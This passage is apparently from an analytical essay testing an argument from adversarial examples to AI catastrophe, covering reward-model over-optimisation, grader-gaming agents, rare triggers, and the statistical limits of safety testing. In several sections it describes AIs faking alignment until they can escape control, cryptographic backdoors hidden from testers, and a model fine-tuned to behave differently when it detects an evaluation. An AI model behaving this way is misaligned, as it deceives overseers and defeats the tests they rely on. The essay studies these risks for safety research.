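Simple noise in the reward model can't explain why the gold score fell. If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of every extra point of score would be real improvement, and quality would keep rising however hard anyone optimised. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to how the reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimised models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

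Larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. The researchers were surprised that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. They warned that none of these models was powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for one that was.

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, disputed how strongly this supported FAR.AI's case. He argued that a reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current version of the main model tends to give, not about every possible answer. If people keep judging fresh answers, they will find the exploits, and the reward model will learn to score them lower. A fragile reward model would then mostly mean that developers need more human judgements, and Greenblatt expected that need to shrink as models improved. He thought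 that a fooled reward model would usually make the product less useful, which companies have good reason to fix.

The analysis by Gao and colleagues gives Greenblatt some support. If developers replace the reward model $k$ times over the same total distance, their formula predicts that the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances add up. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI accepted that the reward model needn't be perfect, but he doubted that human judgements would arrive fast enough once a model had to learn skills beyond human level. He also worried that when developers penalise unwanted behaviour learned from a mistaken reward, training might teach the model to hide the behaviour better instead of removing it. Neither he nor Greenblatt had evidence that settled the matter, but Greenblatt's position seems right for flaws that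 human judges can see and much weaker for flaws that they can't.

Greenblatt also pointed to newer methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model to exploit, and thought they should remove the concern. But they don't seem to prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred answers from models trained this way to reference answers. The results followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. A finite set of preferences evidently supports only a limited amount of optimisation, with or without a separate reward model.

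*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation strictly, as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. It criticises earlier work for often taking the reward model as given, without examining how far the preference data behind it would let a model move from its starting point. The paper analyses the data and the distance as separate budgets. But it describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal, which suggests that developers still can't reliably predict at what point the true reward will start to fall.

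This evidence supports premise 2 better than misread pictures do, because the failure is in the model's behavior. But it fits poorly with the claim that catastrophic failures stay hidden. The gold score fell on ordinary prompts, and anyone with access to it would have noticed. Testers needed a reliable way to grade outputs more than they needed a rare input. The failure would stay hidden only if they graded their tests with the same reward model, whose scores kept rising while the gold score fell, or with another that shared its errors.

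### An agent that wants diamonds

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that nobody will build a grader that a clever enough optimiser can't fool. He thinks the right response is to avoid building agents that aim at a grader's output. Turner's essay *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first, he would behave the same either way. A son who cares about working hard gains nothing by fooling her. But one who cares about her ratings will find more ways to earn high ones without working as he gets cleverer, so her judgement has to be sound about every plan he could think of.

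Turner's main example is an agent that is supposed to produce diamonds and is deciding what to think about next. It could look for a better way to synthesise them, or it could explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, one of which might trick it into believing that the plan yields an enormous number of diamonds. If the agent wants the highest possible rating for its plan, the second option is attractive because being tricked would produce a very high rating. But if it wants diamonds, it works on synthesis, because it predicts that being tricked would leave it with few of them.

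The diamond-seeking agent also has flaws in its judgement. Anyone who picks the best-looking of many options will tend to pick one they have overrated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Turner accepts that his agent might do this by accident, but argues that it has no motive to seek out its own errors and some motive to avoid them. He advises against designs like the planner in the previous section, which scored billions of plans and carried out the one with the highest score. If he is right, a system can have many exploitable flaws without its own operation driving it toward them.

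He adds that values needn't be perfect to work. A person's liking for sweets consists of thousands of small habits, and someone who lost one of them would still like sweets.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how anyone would produce such an agent. Turner suggests taking a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, which requires someone to judge when it has. Shah imagined trainers who mistake a picture of diamonds for the real thing and reward the agent, making it slightly more inclined to make pictures. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, do everything its trainers hoped for, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Such an agent would pursue the wrong thing with all its ability, which is quite different from losing one habit among thousands.

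Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner had hidden the conflict without removing it. The agent's idea of a diamond may differ slightly from the programmer's. If the agent exploits that difference, the programmer sees a loophole, but to the agent it is an excellent way to make diamonds. An agent that maximises a grader's score exploits a similar gap between the programmer's idea and the grader's.

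Shah also doubted that wanting diamonds protects an agent from errors at the edges of its own concept of a diamond. He described an agent that runs factories and finds a more efficient process that leaves impurities in the stones. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for efficiency keeps leading it to the cases where its concept is least clear. Turner answered that this agent would still want to avoid mistakes, whereas one that maximises ratings looks for them. Shah disagreed, because an agent that reflects on its grader might want to avoid the grader's errors too. Turner eventually attributed their remaining disagreement to how much work each design would take to get right.

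Turner seems right about an agent that already has the intended aim. Its flaws of judgement are mostly ordinary, and his argument is a good reason not to treat every flaw as a potential disaster. But training has to produce such an agent first, and Shah's reply on that point is hard to answer. An agent may end up wanting pictures of diamonds because its trainers once mistook a picture for a real diamond, even if the agent itself can tell the two apart.

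So a fooled judge can produce a misaligned agent, and the objection fails if it means that mistakes of perception have nothing to do with goals. But Premise 2 overstates when it calls goals "as exposed" as perception. Szegedy and colleagues found a failure close to every picture they tried, and there is no comparable result for goals. How exposed goals are also depends on how hard developers optimise against a fallible judge and how often they check that judge against something better. Finding out how often training leaves a capable system with the wrong aim requires experiments on agents, such as those on goal misgeneralisation, rather than more examples of fooled classifiers.

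## The objection that a safe AI need not behave well on every possible input

Premise 4 is that a powerful system will encounter the inputs that trigger its worst failures, or that something will seek those inputs out. If that is false, a system could work safely for as long as anyone used it, even if there were countless inputs on which it would do something terrible. Several writers think the argument from adversarial examples goes wrong here, because it assumes that bad inputs will occur just because they exist.

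### Breaking points in people

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope claims that every person, however moral, would act badly on some inputs, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion. Few people would conclude that everyone has bad values, so alignment can't require good behaviour on every possible input either.

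Pope thinks we should look at whether a system moves towards such inputs or away from them. People who know that torture would break them try to stay away from torturers. An AI that knew attackers could trick it, and didn't want them to, would take precautions too. Pope expects this preference to be far easier to instil than immunity to every attack, and he thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 already had a weak form of it. When he asked them, they gave answers that favoured avoiding jailbreaks. They also didn't steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make them break their own rules.

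The models' answers are weak evidence, as is any model's claim to be friendly. Their conduct is better evidence, but Pope admits that neither model could yet make itself harder to attack.

His argument resembles Turner's point that an agent which wants diamonds has a reason to avoid fooling itself, and it has the same gap, because it assumes the system already has roughly the right aims. The buying agent that pursues low recorded costs has no reason to avoid situations where it would buy unsafe parts, and would probably seek them out. So whether a system moves towards or away from bad inputs is a good sign of what it wants, but developers would still have to find out which their system does, including in situations they haven't seen.

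Pope also argues that alignment differs from computer security. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none of them, because attackers adapt. But he thinks a training technique that produces an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. He is right that gradient descent is not an adversary. But a 1% chance that a powerful system has bad values is much too high to certify it, even if the chance never rises.

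The comparison with people also leaves out how societies protect against human weakness. Banks require two signatures for large payments, partly because one employee might give in to a threat. Another difference is that an attacker can practise on a language model as often as access allows, and every copy has the same weak points. Someone trying to make a human guard give in has no copies of that guard to practise on, and a method that works on one guard may fail on the next.

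Pope's examples involve suffering, but experiments suggest that invisible changes to a photograph can also influence people slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool a group of image classifiers, then showed the results to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The changes made them more likely to choose the category the researchers had targeted. The same changes turned upside down had less of this effect, although they degraded the pictures about as much.

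*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) dropped the time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the picture showed something else. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

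These are small biases in forced choices, and no participant confidently mistook a cat for something as unrelated as guacamole. But nobody can run gradient descent on a person, so the researchers had to use image changes that fool networks. A direct search might find much worse errors. The experiments mildly support Pope's claim about human imperfection, but they tested perception and have little bearing on how people would act.

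### Strange behaviour on inputs that never arrive

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's behaviour under jailbreaks as a rough guide to how a smarter AI would behave in a new environment. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They see no reason to expect that superintelligent AIs will work in environments that select their inputs adversarially. They point instead to ordinary use, in which millions of people talk to AIs every day, often in situations absent from the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

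The first claim is wrong about how people use AI now. Pope, who shares much of their optimism, had already acknowledged that some users will search for inputs that make a deployed model misbehave, and that ChatGPT quickly failed against a clever prompter. Attackers will presumably have more reason to try as AI systems control more valuable things.

But Barnett and colleagues may be making a narrower point, that a prompt built to break a model isn't a fair sample of the situations it will face, and that behaviour on such prompts may be a poor guide to behaviour on unusual inputs nobody designed. That seems right. Their evidence from ordinary use also counts for something, although it comes from systems that couldn't have killed everyone if they had tried. It also predates the attack on Hugging Face, which was serious misconduct, though nothing like a plot against humanity.

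The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest version of the objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity shortly before joining Anthropic. He grants that current training methods may well produce AIs with strange motives. He calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real option to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over the world. He argues that a safe AI has to behave acceptably on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. It can behave oddly on other inputs, and even on dangerous ones, as long as it doesn't start seeking power.

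Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip these distinctions. They argue that an AI's motives won't generalise perfectly, and then write as if any imperfection were fatal. He accepts that it might be fatal in an AI that pursued its own long-term vision of the universe as hard as it could, because a slightly wrong vision could produce a worthless world. But he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and he thinks such refusals can tolerate more error.

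Carlsmith compares the task of choosing a cat picture from a set of pictures with the task of choosing, from a set of possible actions, one that fits a common-sense reading of the instructions. Adversarial examples can still fool image classifiers, but he thinks classifiers handle new pictures well enough in practice. He sees no difference in principle between the two tasks if the training data for the second are accurate and the AI isn't deceiving anyone. He says he isn't an expert on the evidence about classifiers, and he proposes testing the comparison by training systems on one set of options and trying them on another.

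Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people can disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and still trust each other in most real ones. Likewise, an AI that cares about schmonesty might avoid the same dangerous lies that an honest AI would, even if it gives odd answers elsewhere.

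Carlsmith thinks errors in a system's understanding of a concept matter more when the system pushes that concept to its limit. Recognising an unfamiliar cat, for example, takes a less accurate idea of cats than producing the most catlike picture possible. He hopes that an AI's refusal to go rogue will work like recognition. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

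This is a good answer to the claim that a single adversarial example proves a system unsafe, but it is less convincing for AIs with long-term goals, which Carlsmith expects people to want. Suppose an AI has to earn as much money as possible over ten years without lying. As it plans, it will keep finding profitable actions that are nearly lies, and some of them may fall just outside its concept of lying. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and counts it among the most serious. The search for profit puts the same kind of pressure on the AI's concept of lying as an attacker puts on a classifier. He concedes in a footnote that small errors are bad when a concept has to restrain the powerful pursuit of something else.

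Carlsmith answers that the pursuit and the restraint could come from the same motive. If the AI seeks money only because its instructions tell it to, damage to its motive for following instructions might also weaken its interest in money. The AI would then become less useful, but developers can handle that more easily than a rogue system. A reader commenting under *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* doubts that current training would produce this arrangement, and expects the AI's main planning to aim at outcomes, with the prohibitions as an outer layer that a smarter system could work around. Neither offers evidence that settles the matter, but Carlsmith does describe what a more tolerant design would need.

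### Rare triggers and a billion uses

Whether a system will meet a bad input depends partly on how often people use it. Suppose a harmful trigger turns up by chance in one interaction in 10 billion, and that interactions are independent. If $p$ is the chance per interaction and $N$ is the number of interactions, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

With $p = 10^{-10}$, this gives:

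| Interactions | Expected number of triggers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 billion | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

Running more copies of a system raises $N$, so a failure that would almost certainly never occur in one copy can become likely across all of them.

Carlsmith's partial answer is that if a few instances go rogue on especially weird inputs, the vast majority of the others can help deal with them. This works if the failures are scattered. But suppose the billion interactions come in a thousand batches of a million, and the trigger appears in every interaction in a batch or in none, as might happen with a news story that every copy reads on the same morning. The expected number of failures is still 0.1. The chance of any failure falls to about one in 10 million, but if one happens, a million copies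 fail together and there may be few others left to help.

These figures don't give the chance of a catastrophe, because a triggered failure may do little damage, and most strange outputs are harmless. An estimate of that chance should count only dangerous failures, and Carlsmith's distinction between odd behaviour and power-seeking helps to identify them.

The natural rate $p$ stops mattering once somebody searches for an input that causes a failure. A billion random changes would almost certainly not fool the linear classifier in the first section, but an attacker who knew the weights could fool it on the first attempt. The attacker could then use or publish the input, and anyone could try it on every copy of the system. The risk then depends on how hard the search is, who has access to the system, and whether anyone notices the attempts.

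Premise 4 is therefore hardly in doubt for attacks by users, because people are already searching for inputs that make AI systems misbehave, and some succeed. It is harder to say how often such an attack could cause a catastrophe. That would require a system able to cause one and an attacker who either wanted it to or badly misjudged what it would do. A user tricking a well-meaning AI into helping with a weapon is also a different problem from an AI that wants power for itself.

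### New situations of the system's own making

On another page of their supplement, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even without hostile users, a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare this to food. Almost everything people in a technological civilisation can choose to eat is extreme by the standards of their ancestors, because people invented new options like ice cream.

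They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system which optimises for only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose an AI runs a factory and decides how much water to take from a river, up to a million litres a day. Each litre adds the same hundredth of a penny to profit, and the AI's objective does not include the fish. If nothing else limits the water, the most profitable plan takes the full million litres, and it would do so even if each litre added only a millionth of a penny.

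Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the fundamental theorem of linear programming, by which a linear objective that has a best value over a region with flat sides reaches it at some corner. Real problems often have diminishing returns, so the best plan may be a moderate one. And if the water had no effect on profit, directly or indirectly, there would be no incentive to use more or less of it. Carlsmith calls arguments of this kind notably insufficient as a rigorous case for expecting slightly wrong values to lead to worthless outcomes. But the factory example needs only a small incentive and an omission, and real objectives will plausibly contain both.

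Carlsmith quotes the claim about constant novelty and accepts that it could come true, but he doubts that it has to. He suggests two ways to keep the change small. First, developers could raise an AI's capability only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it any. The AI would then meet new opportunities, but its capability wouldn't be changing at the same time. Second, developers could keep training the AI on the job by reviewing a random sample of its work. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks people would review, the dangerous inputs wouldn't necessarily look different from the ones it was still learning from.

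Both proposals would help, though sampling protects people only if they can stop or undo whatever the AI does between reviews. A reviewer who checks 1% of the tasks will soon catch an AI that habitually pads expense claims. But if the AI escapes its developers' control during a task that nobody reviews, people may no longer be able to retrain it.

The reader quoted above thinks even asking how behaviour generalises is the wrong approach for very smart AIs. An AI that only wanted reward would work well while it couldn't escape control, and it would be no surprise if it stopped once it could. Both behaviours would come from the same goal, without the AI misreading anything. Carlsmith treats this kind of deception as a separate problem. He says he is very worried about it, and that it is a real difference from image classifiers, which don't try to mislead people about their later behaviour by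 doing well on tests.

His case about generalisation therefore applies only to AIs that aren't faking. Because superintelligent work is novel, those AIs are more likely to meet inputs their tests missed, but this doesn't establish that they will respond by seeking power. AIs that are faking will seek power when they have the opportunity, and as they become more capable, they will probably get that opportunity without an attacker's help.

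### First failures and second chances

People who can recover from a failure can find its cause and make the next one less likely. But when a failure would be irrecoverable, the chance of at least one is what matters. A 9.5% chance of a fault that engineers will then fix may be acceptable for many products, but it would be an absurd risk to take with everyone's lives.

Barnett and colleagues share the earlier view that gradual progress will give people more than one try at aligning a superintelligence. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but can't easily take over the world. They say AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, when they can resist control only in some circumstances and people can watch for problems and correct them. Genetic engineering for intelligence would also give people many generations to learn from before anyone became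 powerful enough to defeat everyone else. They say this method already works for language models, which became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

Those failures were common and people survived them, so OpenAI could learn from them. A rare failure might give no warning. If a flaw is triggered once in 10 billion uses, there is a 90.5% chance that it would never appear in a billion uses of an intermediate system, and the developers would not know to fix it. They might then carry the same flaw into a more powerful successor. Deliberate deception would make past behavior even less informative, since a system that expected to fail if it acted now would have a reason to wait.

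The middle stage could still produce useful warnings. Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that an AI would face almost no downside to taking over, so any desire for power would be enough to make it try. An intermediate system would face a real chance of failure. It might hold back because of that risk or because it was averse to the methods required, or it might try too early and get caught. None of this requires perfect motives, and people would learn a good deal from a failed attempt.

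Gradual progress therefore does more to prevent a first irreversible failure if early systems fail in ways that people notice and that resemble the later danger.

Carlsmith concedes that the standard of reliability should be radically higher for an AI that might destroy the world than for an image classifier, and he calls building powerful AIs with alien motives "extremely scary". He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that building such AIs could work, but he wants people to try very hard to avoid betting on it. He proposes using AIs of intermediate ability, which follow instructions about as reliably as current ones do, to help find a safer way to build the stronger ones. People would still need good grounds for trusting the intermediate AIs with that work.

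## How much a finite number of passed tests can establish

According to premise 5, no feasible programme of tests will find all of a system's catastrophic failures before something triggers them. Taken literally, this is hard to deny for any system with a vast range of inputs. But people deciding whether to release a system need only good grounds for believing that failures are rare enough. If the system passes every test and the tests resemble its later use, they can do a short calculation to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate.

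### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on an unknown fraction $p$ of the inputs from some source, and testers draw $N$ inputs from that source independently. The chance that the system passes every test is $(1-p)^N$. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

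If a system passes n randomly sampled tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 passes, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A system used a million times a day under the same conditions could still fail about 300 times a day.

Raising confidence takes fairly few extra tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that if a fault affects one input in 1,000, testers need 2,996 random tests for a 95% chance of hitting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Ruling out rarer failures is harder, because lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

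Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that nobody can infer a language model's overall reliability from a sample of its responses without assuming something about how its errors are distributed. This is right for hand-picked tests but too strong for random ones, because the derivation above works however the errors are distributed. It does assume that inputs in use will come from the same source as the tests.

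The other conditions are easy to break. If 10,000 test prompts are 100 prompts, each in 100 near-identical wordings that pass or fail together, then $N$ is 100 and the bound is 3%. Spelda and Stritecky describe developers repeatedly looking for harmful responses and then retraining the model on the prompts that produced them. After that, passing those prompts is poor evidence that the model would pass new ones.

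If graders notice only a fraction $s$ of the failures, the bound rises to $3/(sN)$, and there is no bound if $s$ is zero. If the grader is a reward model that overrates answers, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, $s$ could be close to zero for some kinds of failure.

### One failure in a billion

Testers need about 3 billion independent passes to bring the bound down to one in a billion. Whether that is feasible depends on what a single test involves.

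Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that thinks one crash by its self-driving car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They say the company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles. Even that would leave a lot of doubt, since a car that averages one crash per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without crashing. To be 95% confident that the crash rate is lower than that, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

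Showing that a system meets the aviation target Navaie cites, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing. That is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for 1,000 machines running in parallel. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this kind of argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered running several separately written programs and comparing their answers, which would help enormously if the programs failed independently. But they argued that experiments could not establish independence at such low failure rates, and that there was not enough reason to assume it.

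Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that if a system has run for some period without failing, and people know nothing else about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same period again. The result is easy to reproduce for separate tests. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after $N$ passes the chance of passing the next $M$ as well is

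$$\frac{N+1}{N+M+1}$$

If all failure rates are considered equally likely before testing, a system that passes 10,000 tests has a 50% chance of getting through another 10,000 uses without failing and only a 1% chance of getting through a million. That starting assumption is very pessimistic, and most engineers know something about what they have built. But if they rely on that knowledge, their confidence comes largely from what they knew before testing. Suppose they are 90% sure that a system has no serious flaw, and that a flawed version would fail once in a million uses. The flawed version would pass 10,000 tests 99% of the time, so a clean run should raise their confidence only to 90.1%.

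Running 3 billion tests may be less impractical for a chatbot than for an aircraft. If each test takes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost a dollar, the run would cost $3 million. The developers would still need a source of prompts that matches future use and a way to grade 3 billion answers. For an agent that works on each task for several hours, the tests would take billions of hours, as they would for an aircraft.

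### The spheres experiment

All of this would hold without adversarial examples. Adversarial examples show that failures can lie close to almost every input a tester samples and still never turn up in the sample.

The clearest demonstration is the concentric-spheres experiment mentioned earlier, from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The experiment used 500 dimensions and more than one kind of network. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million.

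The researchers then started from random points and moved along the sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error. Every point they visited belonged to the population the random tests had sampled, but this time they found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

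The simpler network, with the ellipsoid boundary, shows how this can happen. It squares a point's position along each of 500 axes, multiplies each square by a learned number $\alpha_i$ and adds up the results. If the total is below 1, it classifies the point as belonging to the inner sphere. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is right everywhere only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 numbers were outside that range. The network still passed all its random tests, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its true error rate at about $10^{-20}$.

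Suppose one of the numbers is 1.2 and the others are all 0.8. A random point on the inner sphere has its squared length spread over all 500 axes, so its total is about 0.8 and the network is right. The total exceeds 1 only if more than half of the squared length lies on the axis with the 1.2. Random points almost never come close to that, but a deliberate search can move straight towards it. As in the linear example, the search adds up contributions that would average out under random sampling.

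The random tests correctly indicated that errors were rare, and even understated how reliable the network was. At an error rate of $10^{-20}$, a billion random uses a day for a million years would have about a 0.4% chance of producing an error. But the tests provided no evidence about whether someone could find errors by searching for them.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that rare errors have to be close to typical points in this task. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

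$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in 100 gives a distance of 0.10. An error rate of one in a billion gives 0.27. Making errors ten million times rarer therefore moves them less than three times as far away, in a space where two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

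This holds for every classifier on the spheres that makes any errors, but it does not directly apply to photographs, let alone conduct. Errors are also avoidable. When the researchers trained the simpler network on an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 numbers ended up in the right range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that, by the paper's own analysis, gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack and needs only a modest amount of data. The hidden errors came from how the networks learned and how much data they had, rather than from the task itself.

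Ordinary training may not preserve a good solution, though. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that started with all its parameters in the right range. Its average loss kept falling, but its worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. A developer who watched only the average loss would have thought the model was improving.

### Looking where weaker agents failed

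Testers need far fewer tests if they have some idea where to look. Uesato and colleagues studied simulated agents that either drove a car around tracks or kept a humanoid body standing. They counted hitting a wall or falling as a catastrophic failure.

Failures were too rare for them to learn much from the finished agents, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. From these they trained a model to predict how likely a failure was from each starting condition. They then drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The medians for five agents of each kind were:

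| Agent | Trials to find a failure by random testing | Trials to find a failure by guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

If the humanoid agents fail once in every 110,000 episodes, random testers would need to run about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. That is more than the 300,000 episodes the agents were trained for.

Guided tests can also estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. If testers choose a starting condition more often than it would normally occur, they give any failure there proportionately less weight. For $n$ trials, the estimate is

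$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where $p_X$ is how often a condition normally occurs, $q$ is how often the testers chose it, and $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, if a kind of icy bend makes up 0.1% of normal driving but half of the tests, each crash there counts for 0.002 of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as the testers have some chance of choosing every condition in which the agent can fail.

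This method can require fewer trials than the rule of three, but only if the predictor is good. Uesato and colleagues assume that earlier versions fail in ways related to the final one, and acknowledge that the method is insufficient if they don't. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that has become steadier on its feet, but doubtful for an AI that begins to deceive its testers only once it is capable enough, because its earlier versions would give the predictor no examples of deception to learn from. If the predictor gives a dangerous situation almost no chance of selection, testers will probably miss it in a feasible number of trials and underestimate the failure rate.

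### What three theorems from 2026 prove

Several recent papers claim to prove limits on what testing can show about AI safety. Their mathematics is mostly sound, but some of their conclusions differ little from their assumptions.

Srivastava considers a model with a hidden trigger. It behaves exactly like a safe model except on a set of trigger inputs, which make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs but at least a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs in use. The testers see only inputs and outputs. If they draw $m$ test inputs at random, the average error of any estimate of the risk in use, for at least one of the two models, is at least

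$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where $L$ is how much worse the model behaves on triggers. Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs and 10% of inputs in use, and the model always fails on them. After 10,000 tests, any estimate will be off by at least 2.5 percentage points on average for one of the models. The safe model's true failure rate is zero and the other's is 10%.

By definition, tests cannot distinguish two models that behave identically on every tested input. The theorem adds a lower bound on the error of the resulting estimate. Srivastava says that these are worst-case constructions and that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

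A second result covers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. The proof places the triggers at random, so every choice has the same small chance of hitting one. But this makes the triggers just as rare in use, on average. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the unavoidable error is about one in four million, which would be alarming only if the system were used an enormous number of times or a failure would be catastrophic.

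The most dramatic result uses cryptography to make the triggers practically impossible to find in testing but present in every use. Someone builds a lock into the model, and whoever supplies its inputs in use has the key. Testers can't produce a matching key in any practical amount of time, provided that certain mathematical functions are as hard to reverse as cryptographers believe and that testers can't compute the lock's function in the easy direction. Srivastava notes that the result fails without the second condition. This is good evidence that a saboteur could hide something from black-box testers, but much weaker evidence that training would produce such a lock by accident.

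The main theorem in Santos-Grueiro's paper formalises the first section's point about two systems that differ only outside a test. It assumes that such a pair exists, so the conclusion follows even more directly. The paper adds examples to address the more interesting question of whether real models can differ in this way.

In one experiment, simulated agents cross a grid containing lava. During testing, the safe route always has guardrails. A robust agent failed in 0.009% of 100,000 episodes, and an agent built to take risky shortcuts when guardrails were scarce failed in 0.008%. In use, guardrails were present only half the time, and the robust agent failed in 0.024% of episodes while the other failed in 48.381%. The rule of three would have underestimated the second agent's failure rate by a factor of thousands, because the grids in use differed from those in testing. But a tester who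 removed the guardrails from a few grids would have found the problem almost immediately.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama language model to output one label when the instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It did this perfectly on new prompts, so a model can behave differently when it is being tested. When the same instructions were reworded, however, the model chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. Testers who varied their wording would have noticed something odd, even if they didn't work out what the model was doing.

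*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) develops the conflict, mentioned in the first section, between never certifying a misaligned system, never rejecting an aligned one and finishing in a practical amount of time.

Half of the argument rests on computational difficulty. Unless most computer scientists are wrong about a famous conjecture, no method can always check even simple properties of common networks quickly. For systems able to carry out any computation, no method can always do so at all. Agarwal concedes that this stronger result doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, which have limited memory and precision. Both results also concern the worst case, so a particular system may still be easy to check.

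The other half assumes that for any finite set of tests, there are two systems that give the same answers but differ in alignment, so it also assumes its conclusion that finite tests can't separate them. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests elsewhere can't distinguish them. But one test at exactly 0.05 would show whether the system is aligned, unless its threshold is exactly 0.05. The paper gets its lower bound on wrongly rejected systems by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the test points are fixed. Testers who know the boundary in advance can do far better than that bound.

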